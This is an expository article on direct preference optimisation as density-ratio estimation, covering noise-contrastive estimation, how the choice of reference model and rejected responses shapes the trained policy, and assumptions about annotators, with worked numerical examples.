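# Choosing the reference and the rejected outputs when alignment is learned as a density ratio

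## How comparing good and bad outputs yields a density ratio

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the text before it. Developers train the model on a very large body of text and then, usually, on good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many then add preference optimisation, which uses comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt and two responses, and a person or another model has marked one response as better. That response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

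Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names direct preference optimisation (DPO) as the most prominent way to train on such pairs without first building a separate scoring model. Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B all used DPO or a variant. DPO trains one language model, the policy, and keeps a second, the reference model, fixed. The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint from which training starts. The DPO loss depends on the policy's probability of a response only through the ratio of that probability to the reference's probability of the same response.

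Statisticians call such a fraction a density ratio, and a standard way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell samples from the two distributions apart. Applied to preference data, this method would put the distribution of good outputs in the numerator and the distribution of bad outputs in the denominator. In DPO, however, the denominator is the reference. That is odd because the fine-tuned checkpoint used as the reference isn't chosen for producing bad outputs, and the rejected responses in the data often come from a different model.

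The preferred distribution is the distribution of chosen responses, and the rejected distribution is the distribution of rejected responses.

### A classifier that learns a ratio

Take two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same set of outputs. Draw equally many samples from each, shuffle them together, and train a classifier to guess which distribution produced a given output $y$. Bayes' rule gives the best possible guess:

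$$P(\text{from } p \mid y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A logistic classifier computes a score $h(y)$ and outputs $\sigma(h(y))$. Its loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, so the average loss at output $y$ is proportional to

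$$-p(y)\log\sigma(h(y)) - q(y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(h(y))\bigr).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $h(y)$ to zero gives $\sigma(h(y)) = p(y)/(p(y)+q(y))$, so the trained score is the log of the density ratio, $h(y) = \log p(y) - \log q(y)$. If there are $\nu$ times as many samples from $q$ as from $p$, the log-odds shift only by the constant $\log\nu$. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022) point out in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* that the score takes this form without being constrained to, and that training needs only samples, not a formula for either density.

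A case with two possible outputs, A and B, shows the arithmetic. The classifier sees 1,000 samples from each distribution.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under $p$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under $q$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Samples from $p$ | 800 | 200 |
| Samples from $q$ | 400 | 600 |
| Share of samples that came from $p$ | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Odds, equal to the density ratio | 2 | 1/3 |
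| Trained score (log of the ratio) | 0.69 | −1.10 |

If we know $q$, we can recover $p$ by multiplying the ratio by $q$: 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2. The multiplier has to be the distribution that supplied the contrasting samples. Multiplying by 0.5 and 0.5 instead gives 1.0 and 0.17, which don't sum to one. Rescaling them gives a valid distribution, 0.86 and 0.14, that differs from $p$.

The same argument works for pairs. Suppose one member of a pair came from $p$ and the other from $q$, and the classifier must say which is which. For outputs $a$ and $b$, the probability that $a$ is the one from $p$ is

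$$\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b)+p(b)\,q(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right).$$

For the pair A and B, the odds are 0.48 to 0.08, or six to one, which equals A's density ratio of 2 divided by B's of 1/3. A classifier trained on pairs therefore learns differences of log-ratios, and any constant added to all the scores cancels.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, used this fact to fit unnormalised models, which give each output a positive score but whose scores do not sum to one. Dividing each score by the total would fix that, but for images or text the total has far too many terms to compute. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, fails if the missing scaling factor is treated as another parameter, because the likelihood grows without limit as that factor grows.

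Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) sidesteps the sum. The user picks a known distribution $q$, the noise distribution, draws samples from it, and trains a classifier to separate them from the real data. The classifier's score is not a free function. It has the form $\log p_\theta(y) - \log q(y)$, where $p_\theta$ is the model under fit and $\theta$ its parameters, constant included. With equal numbers of real and noise samples, NCE maximises

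$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\log\!\left[1-\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right].$$

The best score is $\log p_{\text{data}} - \log q$. Since $\log q$ is already built into the score, the model reaches this optimum only when $p_\theta$ equals the data distribution. An inflated constant is now penalized, because it makes the classifier mistake noise for data. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) prove that this optimum is unique, provided the noise has some probability wherever the data do. For example, if the noise is always negative and the data are always positive, the model can learn nothing about the data from the comparison.

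We call $q$ the contrast distribution, meaning the one whose samples a learner has to tell apart from the desired ones. According to Gutmann and colleagues, the user must be able to sample from $q$, because its samples serve as the negative examples, and must know its density at least up to a constant, because that density is the denominator of the ratio. In *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) dispute the usual advice on which contrast distribution gives the most accurate fit from limited data.

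### From rewards to the DPO loss

DPO grew out of a different line of work, and its authors did not present it as density-ratio estimation. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward function $r(x,y)$ to human comparisons and then train the policy $\pi$ to produce responses $y$ with high reward for a prompt $x$. The link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

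$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr).$$

A reward gap of 1.1, for instance, corresponds to a win rate of 75%.

Maximising reward alone is risky. The reward function is reliable only near the kind of text on which developers fitted it, and a policy that chases reward may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

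$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is the average log density ratio under $p$. It is zero only when the two agree, and it is not symmetric: in the two-output example $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is 0.33 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is 0.38. With the penalty, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\bigr),$$

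averaged over prompts, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference and beta ($\beta$) sets the price of moving away from it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that this problem has an exact solution and that one can run the solution backwards. Divide the objective by $-\beta$ and gather the terms under one logarithm. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

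$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

minus $\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $Z(x)$ does not involve $\pi$, the minimum lies at $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimal policy is the reference, reweighted by exponentiated reward. If the reference gives A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and A's reward is higher by 1, then at $\beta=1$ the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.64. At $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, it gives A 0.9999. A smaller beta lets the policy move much further.

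Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\Bigl[\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Bigr].$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute for a real language model, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. It cancels. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, take minus the log-likelihood of the observed preferences, and the result is the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

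$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}}_{\text{log-ratio, chosen}}-\beta\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}}_{\text{log-ratio, rejected}}\Bigr)\right].$$

The log-ratio of policy to reference, multiplied by beta, acts as a reward for each response, so the same network is both the language model and its own reward function. Gradient descent on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implied rewards rank wrongly. After regrouping terms, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is beta times the difference between two log-probability gaps, the policy's gap between the chosen and rejected responses minus the reference's gap between them. The reference's gap, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)$,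 is the reference margin.

### The same loss as a classifier

At $\beta=1$ the DPO loss has the form of the pair classifier above, with $\pi_\theta$ as $p$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as $q$. It also matches the ranking version of NCE, which Ma and Collins (2018) analysed in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* and which they trace to work by Jozefowicz and colleagues in 2016, seven years before DPO. In this version, the learner must pick the true output from a set that also contains $K$ noise samples. Each candidate's score is the model's score minus the candidate's log-probability under the noise distribution. When $K=1$ and the model's score is the policy's log-probability, the objective is DPO's, with the reference model as the noise distribution. (Their noise does not depend on the input, while a reference model's probabilities depend on the prompt.)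 Ma and Collins proved that the ranking version recovers the right distribution even when the normalising constant varies from input to input, because the constant cancels as $Z(x)$ does in DPO.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) made the connection to DPO explicit in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They consider a batch with one response from the ideal policy and the rest, the noise samples, from the reference. They use reward labels to train a classifier to identify the ideal policy's response. With two responses, their loss is exactly DPO's in the limit where the higher reward takes all the weight.

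DPO can also be justified by the Bradley-Terry model, under which the origin of the pairs hardly matters. The loss uses the preference labels to fit the odds that annotators prefer one response to another, whoever wrote the two. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) also treats DPO as ratio estimation, but its ratio is these odds, the probability of one ordering of a pair over the probability of the reverse. This justification assumes that annotators' choices follow a reward, whereas the NCE justification assumes that the rejected responses come from the reference.

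### Three jobs for one checkpoint

In DPO, the reference is the starting point, the anchor and the denominator. These roles are easy to confuse because a single checkpoint usually fills all three. *ξ-DPO* (2026), a recent variant of DPO, describes the standard setup, in which the reference is a supervised fine-tuned model and the policy starts out identical to it.

The policy starts with the reference's weights, so every log-ratio is initially zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. The choice of starting point affects where training ends because real runs are short and take small steps (Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth). It would make no difference with unlimited data and a model able to represent any distribution.

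Anchoring the policy to the reference limits drift. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) credits the KL penalty with keeping updates stable and discouraging shifts that would exploit errors in the reward. DPO has no separate penalty term. Instead, the anchor is the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula for the optimal policy, and beta sets its strength. A response with zero probability under the reference therefore has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward. The DPO loss compares the policy and reference only on responses in the data, not on fresh samples from the policy. On other responses, how close the two stay depends on where training started and how the network generalises.

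As the denominator, the reference contributes two numbers per pair, its log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. Lambert notes that one can compute these once and store them, then train without keeping the reference in memory. The numbers don't have to come from the model that supplied the initial weights, so a developer can start from one checkpoint and use another as the denominator. In DPO, however, changing the denominator also changes the anchor, because the same $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ serves as both.

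### What to do without a suitable reference

The recipe of Rafailov and colleagues begins by sampling both responses to each prompt from the reference and then collecting preferences between them. They expected most users to skip that step and reuse public datasets. If the model that generated the dataset is available, they advise using it as the reference. If not, they advise making one, by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses alone:

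$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\bigl[\log\pi(y_w|x)\bigr].$$

Their stated purpose is to reduce the gap between this stand-in and the true, unavailable source of the data.

They followed the full recipe in only the first of their three tasks, writing positive film reviews. For that task, they sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings from their own fine-tuned model and used a sentiment classifier to label the pairs. For summaries of forum posts, the preferences concerned outputs of a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, 170,000 conversations that each end in two responses from an unknown large model, so they followed their own advice and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen responses to serve as the reference. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO was the only computationally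 efficient method they tried whose responses beat the dataset's own chosen ones. The fallback evidently works, but they did not train against any other reference on that task, so the result cannot show whether a different one would have worked better.

Under noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), the advice to fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses looks backwards. The denominator of the density ratio should be the contrast distribution, but this fine-tuning moves it towards the preferred distribution.

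### Where the rejected responses come from

In NCE, the noise samples come from the distribution in the denominator by definition. Preference data do not guarantee that the rejected responses come from the reference distribution. Even in the original DPO recipe, the rejected and reference distributions differ slightly, because each rejected response is the loser of two draws from the reference and so tends to be worse than a single draw.

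Newer datasets depart much further. According to Lambert, most of the popular ones consist of outputs from various models, rated by a strong model. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected responses from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. A label in such data records which model wrote the text. This is nearly the two-sample classification problem, with the large Qwen model as $p$ and the small one as $q$, except that a DPO-style loss divides by the reference, which is neither $p$ nor $q$.

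Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that when beta is one and the rejected responses come from the reference, the optimal policy is the preferred distribution. What does the policy represent when the rejected responses come from another model?

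## What the trained policy equals when the reference and the rejected outputs differ

DPO's population optimum is the policy that minimises the loss given unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. Pan and colleagues derived it for data in which the preferred and rejected responses come from separate distributions, without assuming that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The optimum generally differs from the preferred distribution because both beta and the gap between the reference and rejected distributions distort it.

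### Separate sources for chosen and rejected responses

Fix a prompt. Write $\pi_w$ for the preferred distribution and $\pi_l$ for the rejected distribution, and suppose that both give every output some probability. Each training pair consists of one draw from $\pi_w$ and, independently, one draw from $\pi_l$. With $h(y)=\beta\log[\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ as the implied reward, the DPO loss is

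$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{a,b}\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)\,\log\sigma\bigl(h(a)-h(b)\bigr).$$

This is the loss of the pair classifier described earlier, with $\pi_w$ as $p$, $\pi_l$ as $q$ and $h$ as the score. For any two outputs, the best difference in scores is therefore the difference between their log density ratios:

$$h(a)-h(b)=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}.$$

Setting $h(y)=\log[\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)]$ plus any constant achieves this for every pair at once. Substituting the definition of $h$ and solving for the policy gives

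$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan and colleagues reach the same formula in a different way. They differentiate the loss with respect to the policy's probability of each output and check that the formula makes the derivative zero.

DPO thus estimates the density ratio of preferred to rejected, raises it to the power $1/\beta$, and multiplies the reference by the result. At $\beta=1$ the terms regroup:

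$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_w(y)\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the mismatch factor. It is above one for outputs that the reference produces more often than the rejected distribution, and below one for those it produces less often. The policy equals the preferred distribution only if the factor is the same for every output. Since the reference and the rejected distribution each sum to one, a constant factor must be one, so the two are identical.

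### Four references for the same data

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one good, one middling and one bad. The preferred distribution gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rejected distribution gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the density ratios are 6, 1 and 1/6. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy depends on the reference as follows, with each triple in the same order.

| Reference | Its probabilities | Mismatch factor | Optimal policy |
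|---|---|---|---|
| Same as rejected | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.33, 1.11, 0.56 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 |
| Mostly bad | 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.30, 1.50 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |
| Same as preferred | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 6, 1, 0.17 | 0.92, 0.08, 0.004 |

With the uniform reference, the policy gives the good answer more often than it appears in the preferred distribution. This is an error if the developer wants to reproduce that distribution, but desirable if the developer only wants good answers.

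The "mostly bad" reference gives a worse result. Training raises the good answer's probability twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2, but the bad answer is still the most likely output. The data favour the good answer over the bad one by 36 to 1, while the reference favours the bad one by 90 to 1, so after training the bad answer is still 2.5 times as likely as the good one.

The last row shows the idealised result of the fallback that Rafailov and colleagues recommend, which is to fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses. If that fine-tuning were perfect, the reference would equal the preferred distribution, and DPO would then multiply it by the density ratio again. The policy would overshoot the preferred distribution, moving further from the rejected one. That is harmless in this example, but it would be less so if the chosen responses differed from the rejected ones in some incidental respect,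 such as length, because DPO would exaggerate that difference too.

The training loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.693, in all four rows. Its minimum is also the same, 0.364, because the optimal $h$ is the same. The implied rewards rank the three answers correctly in every row, including the one where the policy mostly produces the bad answer. A developer who monitored only the loss, or the share of pairs that the implied rewards rank correctly, could not tell which row they were in.

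### What a smaller beta does

Matching the reference to the rejected distribution recovers the preferred distribution only at $\beta=1$, and developers rarely use that value. Pan and colleagues report that values between 0.03 and 0.1 are common. With a matched reference the general formula becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_l(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the three-answer example, $\beta=2$ gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so the policy does not reach the preferred distribution. At $\beta=0.5$ the probabilities are 0.92, 0.08 and 0.004, the same as in the last row of the table. At $\beta=0.1$ the good answer has all but about one part in twenty million of the probability.

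An equivalent objective, also due to Pan and colleagues, helps to explain the overshoot. They show that the optimal policy also minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_l)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The training loss is the policy's distance from the preferred distribution, minus its distance from the rejected distribution, plus $\beta$ times its distance from the reference. When the reference equals the rejected distribution and $\beta=1$, the last two terms cancel, leaving only the distance from the preferred distribution. With the same reference and $\beta=0.1$, nine tenths of the subtracted distance remains, so the policy can lower its loss by moving past the preferred distribution, farther from the rejected one.

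The first two terms sum to the negative of the policy's average of $\log[\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)]$, so this log-ratio acts as the reward. It need not match anyone's judgement of quality. If a dataset builder instead drew the example's rejected responses uniformly from the three answers, the ratios would change from 6, 1 and 1/6 to 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, although nobody's opinion of the answers had changed. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback may converge to very different policies when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails.

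A small $\beta$ also favours outputs with a high ratio over outputs that are common among the chosen responses. Add to the example a rare answer with probability 0.001 under the preferred distribution and 0.0001 under the rejected one. Its ratio is 10, compared with 6 for the good answer. With a matched reference and $\beta=1$, the policy gives it probability 0.001, the same as the preferred distribution. At $\beta=0.1$ it gets about 14% of the probability, and at $\beta=0.05$ about 96%. An answer that is very rare among the chosen responses can therefore get most of the probability because it is even rarer among the rejected ones. Such ratios are also the hardest to estimate, since they depend on a handful of examples.

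One could solve the formula for a reference that recovers the preferred distribution at a smaller beta. At $\beta=0.5$, that reference would have to give the three answers probabilities of 0.004, 0.08 and 0.92, which is considerably worse than the rejected distribution. One can also hold the reference fixed and solve for the rejected distribution, as *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) does for chosen responses from the reference.

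### Outputs that appear in neither data set

Real prompts have far more possible responses than any dataset covers. Suppose the example has a fourth answer that has some probability under the reference but none under the preferred or rejected distribution. Its density ratio is zero divided by zero, so the formula is undefined for that answer.

The loss doesn't assign it one either. The fourth answer is in no pair, so its implied reward never enters the sum, and the loss depends only on the proportions among the other three. With a reference that matches the rejected distribution on those three, all of the following policies have the minimum loss of 0.364:

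- 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for the unseen answer
- 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.5 for the unseen answer
- 0.006, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.99 for the unseen answer

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives a starker case with a single pair. A policy that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected response zero minimises the DPO loss just as well as one that gives the chosen response a probability of 1. The first policy can spread its remaining 0.9 over any other responses.

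Which of these policies a training run reaches depends on the model and the optimiser. Pan and colleagues state that a gradient step does not change the probability of an output outside the data. But their proof treats each output's log-ratio as changing separately, and does not require the probabilities to sum to one. When the probabilities must sum to one, the probability of an output outside the data can change even if nothing acts on it directly.

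In a model with one adjustable score per answer and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, plain gradient descent from the reference at $\beta=1$ never changes the unseen answer's score. Its probability still changes because the other scores do. With a uniform reference, it falls from 0.25 to 0.12. With a reference that gives the unseen answer 0.10 and splits the rest in the "mostly bad" proportions, it rises to 0.27, because training takes so much probability away from the bad answer. In a real network, all responses share the same weights, so the unseen answer's score also changes, in a direction that depends on which training responses it resembles.

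### Pairs whose labels follow a Bradley-Terry rule

The formula of Pan and colleagues fits data such as the Qwen pairs behind Olmo 3, where the label records which model wrote the text. In the original DPO recipe, both responses come from one model and an annotator then compares them. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies the responses, and suppose that the annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with reward $r$. The data contain $a$ as the chosen response and $b$ as the rejected one with probability

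$$2\,\mu(a)\,\mu(b)\,\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr),$$

and the reverse with probability $2\,\mu(a)\,\mu(b)\,\sigma(r(b)-r(a))$. The factor $\mu(a)\mu(b)$ is the same in both, so it drops out of the odds, which are $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$. The optimal implied reward is $r$ plus a constant, so the optimal policy is the solution of the KL-penalised objective from which DPO began, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$ rescaled to sum to one. This formula contains neither the sampling distribution nor the rejected distribution, so there is no mismatch factor. A developer could sample the pairs from a different model and, with unlimited data, train the same policy.

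The two responses can come from different sources. If one model writes $a$ and another writes $b$, the probability of drawing this pair still multiplies both orderings equally and cancels, as long as the label depends only on the text and not on which model wrote it.

Kim and colleagues give a rule that covers both kinds of data. For any two outputs, the optimal policy's odds equal the reference's odds multiplied by the preference-data odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. The two kinds of data differ in what the preference-data odds measure.

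| | Label records the source | Label follows a Bradley-Terry annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Typical data | A large model's answers against a small model's | Two samples from one model, which a person compares |
| Implied reward | $\log\,[\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)]$ | $r(y)$ |
| Population optimum | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, rescaled | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled |
| Effect of sampling from another model | Changes the optimum | None |

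The first formula gives the wrong answer for annotated pairs if all the winners are collected into $\pi_w$ and all the losers into $\pi_l$, because the winner and the loser of the same comparison are not independent. A mediocre response can beat a bad one but would lose to a good one, so its win is evidence about the quality of the response it beat.

In the example, if both responses are drawn uniformly from the three answers and the annotator's rewards are $\log 6$, 0 and $-\log 6$, the good answer beats the middling one 6 times out of 7 and the bad one 36 times out of 37. With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, DPO's optimal policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02. Their frequencies are 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15 among the winners, and 0.15, 0.33 and 0.52 among the losers. Inserting these frequencies into the formula for independent responses gives probabilities of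 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. DPO would learn this second policy if the dataset were shuffled so that each winner was paired with a random loser. Shuffling keeps the same chosen and rejected responses but removes the information about which response beat which.

Pan and colleagues assume independence for simplicity, and say that their formula agrees with the usual one in certain cases when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The independence assumption describes two-model datasets well and annotated pairs roughly.

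### When the annotator is not quite Bradley-Terry

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that DPO's optimum is the same for every sampling distribution if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The calculation above, in which the sampling distribution cancels, proves the "if" direction. For the other direction, suppose the optimum never changes. When the sampling distribution concentrates on two outputs, the optimum must reproduce the win rate between them. The same policy must therefore reproduce the win rate for every pair, which is possible only if one set of rewards explains all the win rates.

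Suppose annotators prefer answer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two rates predicts 69% for the third. If nearly all samples are A or C, DPO fits the direct comparison, and A's implied reward exceeds C's by 0.41. If nearly all samples are B, the informative pairs compare A or C with B, and the gap is 0.81. At $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of A over C, relative to the reference, by about 58 in the first case and about 3,300 in the second.

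More data would not help, since both figures already assume unlimited data. Chen and colleagues argue that human judgements almost never satisfy the Bradley-Terry model. If so, the source of the responses affects the trained policy even when annotators judge only the text, though less directly than the mismatch factor does.

### The same data under two assumptions about annotators

A preference dataset doesn't determine the ideal policy. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson et al., 2023) supposes that each annotator has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over outputs, and that training aims to recover it. Recovering $p^*$ requires an assumption about how it produces choices.

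The simplest assumption is the Luce choice rule, under which an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $p^*(a)/[p^*(a)+p^*(b)]$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log p^*$ as the reward. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such choices learns $\log p^*$ up to a constant, provided every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. In a simulation with outputs on a line and a two-peaked $p^*$, a small neural network trained on 32,768 comparisons recovered both peaks.

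They then consider a wider family of rules, in which the annotator's score for an output is

$$f(y)\,\log p^*(y)+g(y),\qquad f(y)>0,$$

and the chance of preferring $a$ to $b$ is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the model's loss uses the same $f$ and $g$ with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $p^*$, the optimal policy is exactly $p^*$. The DPO loss has $f=\beta$ and $g=-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It therefore recovers $p^*$ if annotators also score outputs relative to the reference, which Dumoulin and colleagues suggest could happen if people reward only improvements and correct for the base fluency of a text. If annotators instead follow the Luce rule, the same loss converges to

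$$\pi_\theta(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;p^*(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

They confirmed this second result by training a one-dimensional model with beta set to 1, 4 and 16. The learned curves matched the formula.

The "mostly bad" reference gives the good, middling and bad answers probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. If the data favour good over middling, and middling over bad, by 6 to 1, DPO at $\beta=1$ produces a policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The comparisons, the loss and this policy are the same whether the annotator chose by the Luce rule or the relative rule, but the preference distribution they imply is different. The policy equals that distribution exactly under the relative rule, but is far from it under the Luce rule, which implies 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02.

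Independent draws from two models also fit this scheme. The data are then like labels from an annotator with $f=1$ and $g=-\log\pi_l$, while DPO at $\beta=1$ uses $g=-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The two versions of $g$ differ by the log of the mismatch factor.

Neither rule is very plausible for whole responses. Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so an annotator who followed the Luce rule would nearly always prefer shorter texts, whereas people tend to slightly prefer longer responses. Dumoulin and colleagues built an artificial annotator from a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the Luce rule, it preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more 97% of the time, even though the model would almost never generate such short sentences. Correcting for length reduced this figure to 5%.

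Annotators also disagree with each other. In another simulation, one annotator liked iced coffee, the other liked hot coffee, and the dataset did not record who had made each choice. The trained model served lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. Something similar happened with language models when one artificial annotator favoured short sentences and the other favoured long ones. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator's own model did. In the coffee simulation, each annotator followed a Bradley-Terry rule but the pooled choices did not, so the sampling distribution would not cancel here either.

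### The reference as a stand-in for bad outputs

People who describe DPO as density-ratio estimation usually treat the reference as the source of the rejected responses. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) derives the DPO loss from contrastive predictive coding, a relative of noise-contrastive estimation in which a model learns to pick the true sample from a set. It assumes that the chosen response comes from the preferred distribution and the rejected one from the reference, and concludes that DPO is a form of imitation learning. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference, starts with one model of the preferred responses and another of the rejected ones. It uses the log of the policy's probability of the chosen response divided by the first model's probability of it, and the same log-ratio for the rejected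 response with the second model. It then replaces both models with the reference to get DPO.

On this reading, the reference stands in for the distribution of bad outputs, and a mismatch is an error. The aim is to imitate the preferred distribution, and the mismatch factor measures how far the policy misses it. A developer should therefore make the reference match the rejected distribution or change the loss. This reading suits datasets in which the label records each output's source. The rejected distribution is then part of what the classifier learns, and dividing by a different distribution leaves part of the rejected distribution in the policy.

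It suits actual practice less well. At a beta of 0.1, the trained policy is far from the preferred distribution even when the reference matches the rejected outputs exactly, so a developer who uses that value isn't imitating the preferred distribution. Imitation isn't always the goal either, since the chosen responses may be only the better of two mediocre samples.

### The reference as a prior

*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats the reference as a prior belief and the comparisons as evidence. On this reading, there is no reason for the reference to resemble the rejected distribution. The reference encodes which responses were plausible before training on the comparisons, and the comparisons add new information. The bad answer's 2.5-to-1 lead in the "mostly bad" row is then the correct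 result of combining prior odds of 90 to 1 for that answer with evidence of 36 to 1 against it. A developer who dislikes the result can find a better prior or use a smaller beta, which gives the evidence more weight.

At DPO's optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the reference times its fitted Bradley-Terry strength raised to the power $1/\beta$. This formula is called the Reference-Tilted Bradley-Terry rule. The strengths are fitted to the observed comparisons, whether or not the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Training on two batches of preferences in sequence, with the result of the first as the reference for the second, gives the same optimum in either order because, as in Bayesian updating, each batch only multiplies the probabilities by its own factors.

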